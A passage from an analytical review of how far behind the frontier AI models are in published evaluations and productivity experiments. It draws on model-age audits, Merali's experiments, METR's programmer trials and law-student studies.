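Other audits measure the model's age on the day the paper comes out, which avoids guessing when the test took place. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications that compared language models or tested them against a standard. Almost 90% were journal articles. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 474 days, or between 15 and 16 months. Gabashvili excluded most papers that gave no model version, so references to "ChatGPT" without a version are less of a problem here.

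| Year of publication | Median model age (days) | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth (days) | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

Part of the early rise was inevitable, since no paper published in 2023 could have tested a two-year-old ChatGPT. The sources of the papers also changed. Almost all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing literature reviews, while almost all those from 2026 came from Gabashvili's own searches.

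The last column is also easy to misread, because it counts any later release in the same company's line of models as a successor, whether or not it does better on the task in question. As companies release models more often, the share of papers whose model already had a successor approaches 100%, even if researchers work no more slowly. Between 2025 and 2026, this share rose by 5 percentage points even though the median age fell slightly.

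*Publishing at the speed of a moving target* (Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026), cited by Gabashvili, analysed 5,343 medical papers and found a median model age of 14.2 months. A newer release was available for 94% of the papers. The 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's collection have the same median model age, but the two collections may share papers, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

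Iacono found younger models in a much smaller set of 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026, with a median age of 281 days. The median was 56 days for preprints, which made up more than a third of the set, and 395 days for journal articles. Iacono picked the papers by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures can't be generalized to the whole field. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested models between 455 and 722 days old, a lag that journal review can't have caused. The authors had clearly rerun at least part of their test on a successor model in only three of the 40 cases.

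Medicine also has the most evidence on randomised trials. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 11,628 relevant papers from January 2023 to June 2026. They used fixed text patterns to find model names in titles and abstracts. For 5,775 papers, they could measure the time between the latest release in the newest model family named and the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (4 months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

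Some of that rise is automatic, because a model family with no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculate that researchers offset 56% of this automatic increase by moving to newer families.

The randomised trials had a median lag of seven quarters, or 21 months, compared with one quarter for preprints. Only 84 of the 11,628 papers were randomised trials, and 58 of those named a model in the title or abstract.

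### How much of the delay is peer review?

Many journals print the date they received a manuscript. Gabashvili found usable dates for 545 journal articles and split each model's age at publication into the time before and after submission. The models' median age at submission was 299 days. Publication took a median of 137 more days, during which the frontier advances by about 5 ECI points at its recent pace. The period before submission was the longer one in 77% of the articles.

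One can also ask when a successor came out. For 538 of these articles the date of the successor's release is known:

- in 398 cases (74%), the successor was already out when the journal received the paper;
- in 96 cases (18%), it came out between submission and publication;
- in 44 cases (8%), it was still not out when the paper appeared.

Of the 494 articles published after a successor to the model they tested was released, 398 (80.6%) had also reached the journal that published them after that release. If the journals had published every paper on the day it arrived, the share with an outdated model would still have been 74%, down from 92%.

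Gabashvili also compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models and the quarter with the newest. The models' average ages at publication differed by 719 days, of which 606 had built up before submission. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it sorts articles by total age, so whichever stage varies more between papers will account for most of the difference, whatever the cause.

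The receipt date also understates the role of peer review, because it comes from the journal that finally published the paper. Any months the paper spent at journals that rejected it count as time before submission. Preprints offer a rough check, since no journal has to accept them. Their models were a median of 218 days old at posting, 81 days younger than those in journal submissions. After adjustment for the year and source of the papers, the difference was 109 days. Earlier rejections could explain some of this difference, as could differences between researchers who post preprints and those who don't. But because models in preprints were already 218 days old without any journal involved, most of the 299 days at journal submission probably has other causes.

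The difference between preprints and submissions disappeared in a fuller analysis that also controlled for which AI model each paper tested. This is unsurprising, since papers from the same year that test the same model can differ little in model age.

Authors also rarely use the review period to add newly released models. Only 11 of 556 articles included a model released after the journal had received the paper, and some of those may reflect wrong dates.

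The 299 days before submission are mostly unexplained. Authors may start with an old model, take a long time to test it, or test it quickly and write up the results slowly. If the labour of testing were the main cause, studies with human graders should use older models than studies with automated grading. They did, with medians of 314.5 and 261 days, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and Gabashvili could identify the type of grader in only 278 of 688 cases. Complicated evaluations used only slightly older models than simple ones did (275 days against 265.5).

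### Do trials choose old models, or finish late?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the 21-month lag of randomised trials comes mainly from researchers' choice of models, which they could change, and less from the time that careful research takes. They call a model family actively developed if it had a release in 2024 or later, and discontinued otherwise. Of the 58 trials, 62% tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among the 22 trials of active families, the lag was almost the same as in other kinds of study (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.55).

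That conclusion doesn't follow, because a slow trial is more likely to end up with a discontinued model. Suppose every research team picks the best model available on the day it starts. One team begins a trial with GPT-3.5 in January 2023, and another begins a simple test with a current model in October 2024. If both publish in January 2025, the whole difference in lag comes from the length of the trial. Yet the audit would put the trial in the discontinued group, so a comparison that leaves out that group would also leave out the effect of slowness.

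Bin Tareaf and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that discontinuation is a property of the model family and not of the study, so sorting papers by it does not sort them by lag. But a study's start date limits which families it can test, and of two studies published on the same day, the slower one started earlier. Sorting by discontinuation therefore removes one of the main ways a long study ends up with an old model. The 22 remaining trials either were quick or used a model family that happened to stay in development.

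The lag measure weakens the comparison further. For an active family, lag starts at the family's latest release before publication, whichever version the researchers used. Two GPT-4 trials published in the same quarter get the same lag even if one took two years and the other two months, and GPT-4 is the model in 11 of the 22 trials. On this measure, trials of active families would look about as current as other studies however long they took.

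The discontinued group is also uncertain, and some of the 62% may be an effect of naming. About nine in ten of the group's papers name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, which the audit treats as one family. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released on 25 January 2024, and under the audit's rule that release would make the family active. Half of the 58 trials also gave no version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, so a 2025 trial in which people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o could count as a trial of a discontinued model.

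The size of the trials' lag depends on whether it is measured by the median or the average. Compared with other empirical studies from the same quarter, trials were 4.62 quarters further behind at the median but 1.57 quarters further behind on average. The difference in averages could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

Researchers' choice of model does matter in some studies. Gringras and Salahshoor found tier lag in 4,014 papers, meaning that a stronger sibling of the tested model was released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Most of these pairs consist of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. GPT-4 was actually released one day earlier, and correcting the date excludes those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54 points. Cost and access are plausible reasons for choosing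 the weaker model, but the audit doesn't measure them.

None of these audits compares the model used in each trial with the models available when the researchers fixed their protocol. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the lag comes from choosing old or cheap models at the outset and how much comes from slow work afterwards. The evidence is consistent with a mixture of the two.

### Are studies "one or two generations behind"?

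The lag in generations depends on what counts as a generation. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at four upgrades within a model family, such as Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found an average gain of about 12 ECI points. On that scale, the median paper was 0.9 generations behind at testing by the headline figure, or 0.3 using only stated dates. The calculation with no assumed delay, which approximates the gap at publication, gives 14.84 points, or 1.2 generations.

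Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead divide the whole period into six generations by date of first release. On average, preprints in medicine were 1.73 generations behind at publication, and randomised trials were 2.81 behind. If every new leader on the ECI counted as a generation, nine months would span five or six generations, since a new leader has recently appeared about every seven weeks.

A typical evaluation study is therefore roughly one or two generations behind the frontier when it is published, if a generation means a major upgrade. The gap is smaller at the time of the test, and it is larger for randomised trials in medicine. After publication, it grows by more than one generation a year at the current pace.

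### From model tests to productivity experiments

Hardly any of the audited papers resemble a productivity experiment. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 19 prospective randomised trials, 1,857 studies that used simulated scenarios and 1,704 that set exam-style tasks.

Peer review accounts for a larger share of the delay in economics journals than in Gabashvili's articles, which took 137 days from submission to publication. Hadavand and colleagues found that leading economics journals took an average of 26.4 months from submission to acceptance. If an experiment reached such a journal with a model 299 days old, the model would be about three years old on acceptance, and review and revision would account for nearly three quarters of its age. Peer review is therefore the main reason for old models in economics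 journals, though not in working papers.

The models tested in the best-known experiments vary too much in age for one figure to describe them all. Noy and Zhang tested a model that was 100 days old when their paper first became public and 226 days old when it appeared in a journal. For Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the ages were about three years and about five years.

The medical trials are the best available substitute for a larger sample of field experiments, because such trials usually study people who work with a model or receive its advice. Their median lag of 21 months is a better first estimate for a published field experiment than the figures for tests of models alone. But that median comes from only 58 trials and depends on a doubtful date for "ChatGPT".

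Nobody has audited how often productivity papers generalise to "AI" as a whole, but some of the best-known ones do so in their titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their study of a GPT-3 assistant "Generative AI at Work", and Cui and colleagues described trials of an early GitHub Copilot as evidence on "the effects of generative AI". Becker and colleagues instead put "Early-2025 AI" in their title, so later readers can see how old the evidence is.

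## How much do measured effects change with a newer model?

A productivity result from an old model is out of date only if a newer model would have produced a different result. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people older or newer models within one experiment, or by repeating an old experiment with new tools. In two large experiments where people worked with an assigned model, tasks took roughly 8% to 10% less time for each year of model progress, though the 8% figure is less certain than it appears. Trials with programmers suggest much faster change, but the later trial is hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

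### Translators with 13 models

Merali ran the earlier of the two experiments in 2024, with 300 professional translators hired through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr. They translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated a text without help, to measure skill, and then five more texts that took about ten minutes each. Merali randomly assigned translators to do those five alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded each text on a seven-point scale, and an average of 6 or more earned a $2 bonus.

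The models differed in *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train them. With a model that had ten times the training compute, translators took 12.3% less time and scored 0.25 points higher. Averaged over all 13 models, AI cut the time per text from 601 to 414 seconds, or 31%.

Larger models helped the slower translators most. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 21.1% for translators who had taken longer than the median on the first text, and by 4.9% for the others. If other jobs follow this pattern, a newer model would change the results most in studies of less skilled workers.

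Converting the 12.3% to a yearly rate requires the growth rate of training compute, which Merali puts at about 6.1-fold a year in the later experiment. That is 0.79 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 6.1), so a year of progress would cut translation time by about 10%. Larger models also tended to be newer, so this figure probably includes some of the gains from better training methods.

Merali used the translation results to estimate what two older experiments would have found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the trial. By this estimate, translators would have gained 54.9% as much from a model the size of the one in the customer-support study as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 72.8% as much from one the size of the model in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. Dividing the original effects by these shares raises the customer-support gain from 14% (the figure in an early draft) to 25.5%,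 and the time saving in writing from 40% to 54.9%.

This correction assumes that gains grow with model size in the same proportion in every job. Merali considers this assumption cautious, because translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI. But the part of the customer-support gain that came from passing on the best workers' replies may not grow with model size. The method also becomes unreliable over long periods. For the models of 2030, it raises Noy and Zhang's 40% time saving to 84.4%, and for somewhat larger models it gives an impossible saving of more than 100%.

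### Consultants, data analysts and managers

In the 2025 experiment, Merali gave just over 500 professionals tasks from their own fields, again with one of 13 models or none. One manager's task was to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Other tasks involved analysing a test of two product versions or making presentation slides. The tasks took an average of 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an expert gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

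Merali estimated the effect of newer models with a regression on release date. In outline it is

log(time taken) = task effect + β × (months from November 2022 to the model's release) + error

The estimate of β is −0.0069 (standard error 0.0033), so a model released a year later is associated with about 8% less time (e^(12 × −0.0069) − 1 ≈ −0.08). The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 15% less time per year.

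The regression also includes the people who worked without AI, coded as if they had used a model from November 2022. This can produce a trend where none exists. Suppose there are only two models, released 12 and 24 months after that date, and both cut task time by 15%. If a third of the participants use each model and a third work without AI, the regression estimates that task time falls by 7.8% per year of model progress, even though the newer model is no better than the older one.

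Comparing only AI users avoids the problem, but the evidence is much weaker. A tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 6% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% less to 6% more. Merali reports no release-date estimate for AI users alone. A yearly gain of 8% is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the newer models saved no more time than the older ones.

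Results for quality suggest that the problem occurs in practice. When Merali includes people without AI, grades on analysis and writing tasks appear to rise by 0.38 points per year of model progress, with strong statistical significance. Among AI users alone, grades don't rise with training compute. They stay near 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI.

The models' own work did improve. When Merali had experts grade answers that the models wrote without human help, grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute. Participants improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own. The strongest models scored 5 to 6 on their own, but people who worked with them handed in worse work than the models had produced alone. The bonus can't explain why people fell below 5, since submitting the model's answer unchanged would often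 have doubled their pay, though it offered no reward for raising a grade from 5 to 6. At least in this experiment, testing the models alone would have shown rapid progress in quality that the people using them did not achieve.

The results also depend heavily on how productivity is measured. People with AI took only 6% less time on average, a difference that chance could explain, yet their base earnings per minute were 81% higher after adjustment for profession and task. Both can be true because a few very fast workers raise average earnings per minute far more than they lower average time. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes without AI, and with it one takes 8 and the other 38. Average time falls by 8%, but at $15 a task, average earnings per minute rise by 89%. Some estimates of AI's effect on economic growth combine the 81% with the 8% yearly trend, so they are subject to the uncertainty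 in both figures.

All participants used a chat window that took in and produced text, with limited access to other tools. This matters most for what Merali calls agentic tasks, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.18 on agentic tasks, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The time taken also fell more slowly on agentic tasks, by 4.8% a year compared with 10.7%. However, controlling for participants' background raises the agentic figure to about 10% a year, still with wide uncertainty, so there is little evidence that progress was slower on those tasks.

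Merali cautions that testing the models through a chat window may understate what they could do. Someone with a coding agent in 2026 can have it open the spreadsheet, build the chart and check the result. An experiment that leaves those steps to the participant can't measure how much newer models have improved at them.

### A 40% time saving, read 1.3 years later

Suppose that a trial finds that AI cuts the time for a task from 60 minutes to 36, a saving of 40%. The model is 474 days old when the paper comes out, the median that Gabashvili found for evaluation studies, or 1.3 years. If each year of progress cuts the time with AI by 8%, the task would take

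36 × 0.92^1.3 ≈ 32.3 minutes

with a model released on the day of publication. The saving rises from 40% to 46%. In terms of output, the worker goes from 1.67 tasks an hour to 1.86, compared with 1 without AI.

The 8% applies to the time the task still takes, so the saving grows by less than 8 percentage points a year. The confidence interval around the 8% gives savings of 40% to 51%. On these figures, a typical lag changes the size of the effect but not the main conclusion that AI saves a lot of time on the task.

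### One research task with two Claude models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) compares two recent models more directly. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a *fine-tuning* script, a program that trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

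That is a 45% cut in working time between two models released within the same year. Everyone had AI, so nobody had to agree to work without it. But the result comes from a single task that suits AI well, because a program can run the script, time it and try again. Progress on such a task usually slows as the easy improvements run out, so a modest lead in the final result can save hours. Fable and Opus are also separate product lines, so part of the difference may reflect tier rather than release date.

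### Programmers in early 2025

METR's two trials with programmers allow a comparison over time within one kind of work. For the first, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who maintained open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

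The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, participants could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR defined the effect as

S = (mean time with AI allowed) / (mean time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by the programmers' own advance estimates those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for that difference brought the figure down to 19%.

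The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, giving them details of the trial's design and the projects and offering payments of up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% cut in time and the machine-learning experts 38%. In this case, both groups were far too optimistic about the AI of the day.

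Only some of the likely causes of the slowdown depend on the model. The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI produced and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A more reliable model would reduce that burden. But the programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for any assistant to add, however new the model.

Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same people on the same projects. They had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, while leaving out tests and documentation or breaking the project's style rules. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant predicted that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

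### The second trial with programmers

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones, some from smaller and younger projects. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
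| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In its February update, METR (2026) reports a "speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI, so programmers got through about 22% more work per hour (1/0.82). The minus sign makes this easy to misread as a slowdown. Some posts treated the figure as settled, announcing that new METR research had shown an 18% productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) objected to them in *METR's developer productivity research*.

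Neither of the late-2025 estimates rules out that AI had no effect. Their precision-weighted average is a fall in time of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is somewhat stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31%, from an average of 1.19 across all 16 original programmers to 0.82 for the ten who returned. Treating the two trials as independent gives an interval for that drop of about 5% to 50%. However, the ten who returned may have differed from the others from the start.

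The participants' behaviour is a bigger problem than the sample size. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more programmers declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

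A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 30% of the time. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial covers seven tasks and finds a saving of only 17%. Randomly assigning which of those seven tasks get AI doesn't correct for the missing three. Losing the programmers who benefit most from AI also lowers the estimate.

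Some participants also abandoned tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people mostly abandoned long tasks, the average time without AI would look shorter than it should, which would again make AI look less useful. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

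METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these programmers. That seems right for the bias from missing tasks and people, but we can't tell from it how much larger the true effect is. Better AI also doesn't explain all of the reluctance, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Task selection had also begun earlier. The participant who warned against citing the first trial had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. If the bias grew between the trials, as METR believes, the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

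### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR separately asked how much faster they worked because of AI, and the median answer was 3 times.

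METR distinguishes value from speed because AI also changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a data display that would have taken a week by hand. The work is much faster, but the researcher would otherwise have skipped it, and the display may add little to the project.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. In the first trial, programmers' estimates of the time saved were wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of the seven, and it judged both of their claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those who did may have been unusually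 keen on AI.

If people overstate the gain by a similar factor each year, the trend over time may be more accurate than the levels. The first trial, run around the date of the 1.3 estimate, found that AI slowed programmers to 0.84 of their normal speed (1/1.19). If the survey respondents overstated their gains by the ratio of those two numbers, about 1.5, the March 2026 figure of 2 would shrink to about 1.3. That is close to the 1.22 that METR measured for the returning programmers in late 2025. The comparison mixes value with speed and covers different people, so the agreement may be partly luck.

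Surveys of AI's effects generally show larger gains than experiments do. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own two, date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more without supervision. Some of the difference could therefore reflect real progress in the models rather than respondents' wishful thinking.

### Law students with three generations of models

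Overlapping teams ran a series of three trials in law. In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 students at the University of Minnesota write four documents typical of a junior lawyer's work: a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They randomly assigned which documents each student wrote with GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it.

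GPT-4 cut the time for the four tasks by 24%, 32%, 21% and 12%, an average of 22%. Quality changed little, by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a four-point grading scale. Choi and colleagues called their results "almost certainly" a lower bound on how much AI could improve legal efficiency, partly because the models had already improved since the experiment.

The second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), ran in October and early November 2024 with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. It tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product built on GPT-4o that looks up source documents before it answers. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

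Quality clearly improved this time. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six tasks, and Vincent raised it by 8% to 15%. The time savings were much like those with GPT-4, with five of the six tasks taking 12% to 28% less time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% less with Vincent. The GPT-4 trial therefore gave a fair idea of the time AI could save in late 2024, but not of the gain in quality.

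The tasks also changed between the trials, so the model may not explain the whole difference. When Schwarcz and colleagues registered the second trial, they described any comparison with the GPT-4 results as exploratory for that reason (*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The one task in that trial that resembled contract drafting, a non-disclosure agreement, showed no gain in quality, which suggests that the choice of tasks mattered. Participants also reported their own times.

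The early version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview raised productivity, measured as quality divided by minutes, by 34% to 140%. Those figures look too high for the time and quality results. Even a task with both the largest gain in quality (28%) and the largest cut in time (28%) would show only 78% more quality per minute (1.28/0.72). The likely reason, as with Merali's earnings per minute, is that averaging individual ratios gives great weight to the fastest people.

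Schwarcz posted a third trial with Bednar, Cleveland and Erbsen in April 2026. About 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo on an unfamiliar rule, and half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* puts the improvement in the Gemini group's work at 50% to 70%, and that group also finished sooner. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* gives a figure of nearly 60% and reports that recent AI tools produced better work than earlier models.

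The gain in quality grew from almost nothing with GPT-4 to 10–28% with o1-preview and 50–70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Gemini figure comes from a single task, summarising a fixed set of documents, which language models do especially well. In a later stage of the same trial, all the students used Gemini to revise a second memo in 20 minutes. Weak memos tended to improve, but some strong ones got worse.

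The third trial also lagged behind the frontier. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, months before the paper appeared.

### Why the rates differ

The experiments give very different answers about how fast effects change.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Merali, translators | Models with different training compute | About 10% less time per year, and better quality |
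| Merali, consultants, analysts and managers | Models with different release dates | About 8% less time per year, no clear gain in quality |
| Law students | GPT-4, then o1-preview | Similar time savings, better quality |
| METR, returning programmers | Tools of early and late 2025 | 31% less time relative to work without AI |
| METR, one research task | Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | 45% less time to reach the same result |

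In the repeated trials, the 8% rule overestimates the improvement for law students and underestimates it for programmers. Law students saved an average of 22% of their time with GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview 18 months after GPT-4, so the rule predicts a saving of 31% with the newer model (1 − 0.78 × 0.92^1.5), but the measured savings were 28% at most. If programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, the rule predicts that they would still take 9% longer a year later (1.19 × 0.92). In the second trial, which took place less than a year later, tasks took an estimated 4% to 18% less time with AI.

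The way people used the models probably explains much of this. The professionals in Merali's study typed questions into a chat window, while many programmers in METR's second trial had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code. A comparison of early and late 2025 therefore reflects changes in tools and working habits as well as in models. All of these changes make a field study outdated, so the 8% correction is too low for programming.

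The rate also depends on how much of the job AI can speed up. Suppose a task consists of 30 minutes of reading that a person must do and 30 minutes of drafting, and that each new model halves the drafting time. The first model cuts the total from 60 minutes to 45, or 25%. The second cuts the remaining time by 17%, and the third by only 10%, although the models improve at the same rate. Legal work with a packet of sources to read may be closer to this case than METR's research task, where AI could carry out most of the steps.

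People can also use a better model to do better work in the same time, as the law students seem to have done with o1-preview. A study that measures only speed would then find no progress. The reverse happened among Merali's professionals, whose assisted work didn't improve in quality even though the strongest models could have raised it. So how much of a model's progress appears in a trial depends partly on how participants use the model and what the researchers measure.

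Finally, models have improved faster since the first reasoning models came out, with Epoch AI's index rising 14 points a year instead of about 6. Merali's 8% is an average over models from both periods. In the extreme case, if the 8% reflected only the slower pace and time savings rose in step with the index, task time would now fall by about 18% a year (1 − 0.92^(14/6)). The 40% saving in the earlier example would then grow to 53% after 1.3 years, instead of 46%.

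## Do old studies still describe the AI that people use at work?

People use productivity experiments to learn what the best AI can do and how AI is affecting output now. Testing an old model always makes an experiment less useful for judging the best AI. For judging AI's effect on current output, the right comparison is with the models that people actually use, which may also be old.

Suppose that 20% of a company's staff use the frontier model and save 40% of their time, 50% use an older model and save 20%, and the remaining 30% use no AI. The average saving across all staff is 18%. The 20% saving measured in a trial of the older model is much closer to that average than the 40% measured in a trial of the frontier model. But if the company moved everyone to the frontier model, the older model's result would no longer be close to the average.

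### Which models people use

The clearest figures come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who posted data on the daily use of reasoning models in August 2025, three days after the company released GPT-5. Dataconomy's *openai now gives all gpt 5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reproduces them. The share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. OpenAI's first reasoning model had been on sale for 11 months by then. More people had presumably tried one at some point, since these are daily shares, but Willison (2025) took the low starting figures to show how few had ever used ChatGPT's menu to switch from the default, GPT-4o.

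GPT-4o was then 15 months old and about 20 ECI points below GPT-5. A study of GPT-4o published that summer would have been far behind the frontier, but it would have described the model that most ChatGPT users were using.

The AI that people use at work can change overnight, because most people use whatever the supplier makes the default. GPT-5 came with an automatic switch that chose how much reasoning each question needed, so many users moved to newer models without doing anything. The switch also broke for part of a day, which OpenAI said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and OpenAI let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o, as Willison noted at the time. A study of GPT-4o could therefore have gone from a good description of ordinary use to a poor one within a week.

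The default model also depends on what people pay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users in August 2026 and gave paying subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users also got a button that gives Luna more time on harder questions.

The employer's choice of product adds a further delay. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's code-completion tool didn't move to GPT-4 until November 2023, eight months after OpenAI released that model. The Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues analysed were running during those months. They tested a model behind the frontier, but every company that bought Copilot was also using one.

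Suppliers have since become faster. After Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that handles office documents well, Microsoft took two to three months to launch its own version inside Copilot, The Pragmatic Engineer reports. An office that allows only Microsoft's assistant would have waited at least that long. The security and legal checks that Chen and Stratton describe add to the wait. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* describes companies becoming more cautious about AI spending and pushing back against rising prices, which also gives them a reason to choose cheaper models.

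Programmers have changed tools faster than most workers. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code, a coding agent released in early 2025, had signed or written more than 5% of all new public code changes on GitHub by early 2026. The true share is higher, because many programmers submit an agent's work under their own names. A trial of code completion therefore no longer describes the tools programmers use, though its estimate of the effect on output may still hold.

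### Coding agents in 700 firms

Chen and Stratton followed software teams from writing code to releasing the finished product. Their August 2026 draft covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. Their comparison of early adopters with other firms relies on the timing of adoption. They argue that this timing depended largely on how long each firm took to approve a purchase, and plausibly had little to do with how fast the firm was growing. But a firm that approves software quickly may be better run in other ways.

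With coding assistants, the older kind of tool, lines of code rose by 12%, *commits* (saved changes to the code) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. With coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a system in which teams list tasks as "issues" and mark them as resolved once the code is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved issues rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found that the average didn't change. They also found no clear effect on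 the firms' total employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

The study's 14 November 2026 update includes data up to August, and Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code with agents | +30% | +44% |
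| Pull requests with agents | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues with agents | No clear rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for finished work is just above the range in the August draft. Five more months of data changed the estimate, even though the draft was recent. Better agents are one likely reason, but firms had also had more time to learn how to use them, and the sample had changed, so progress in the models can't explain the whole difference.

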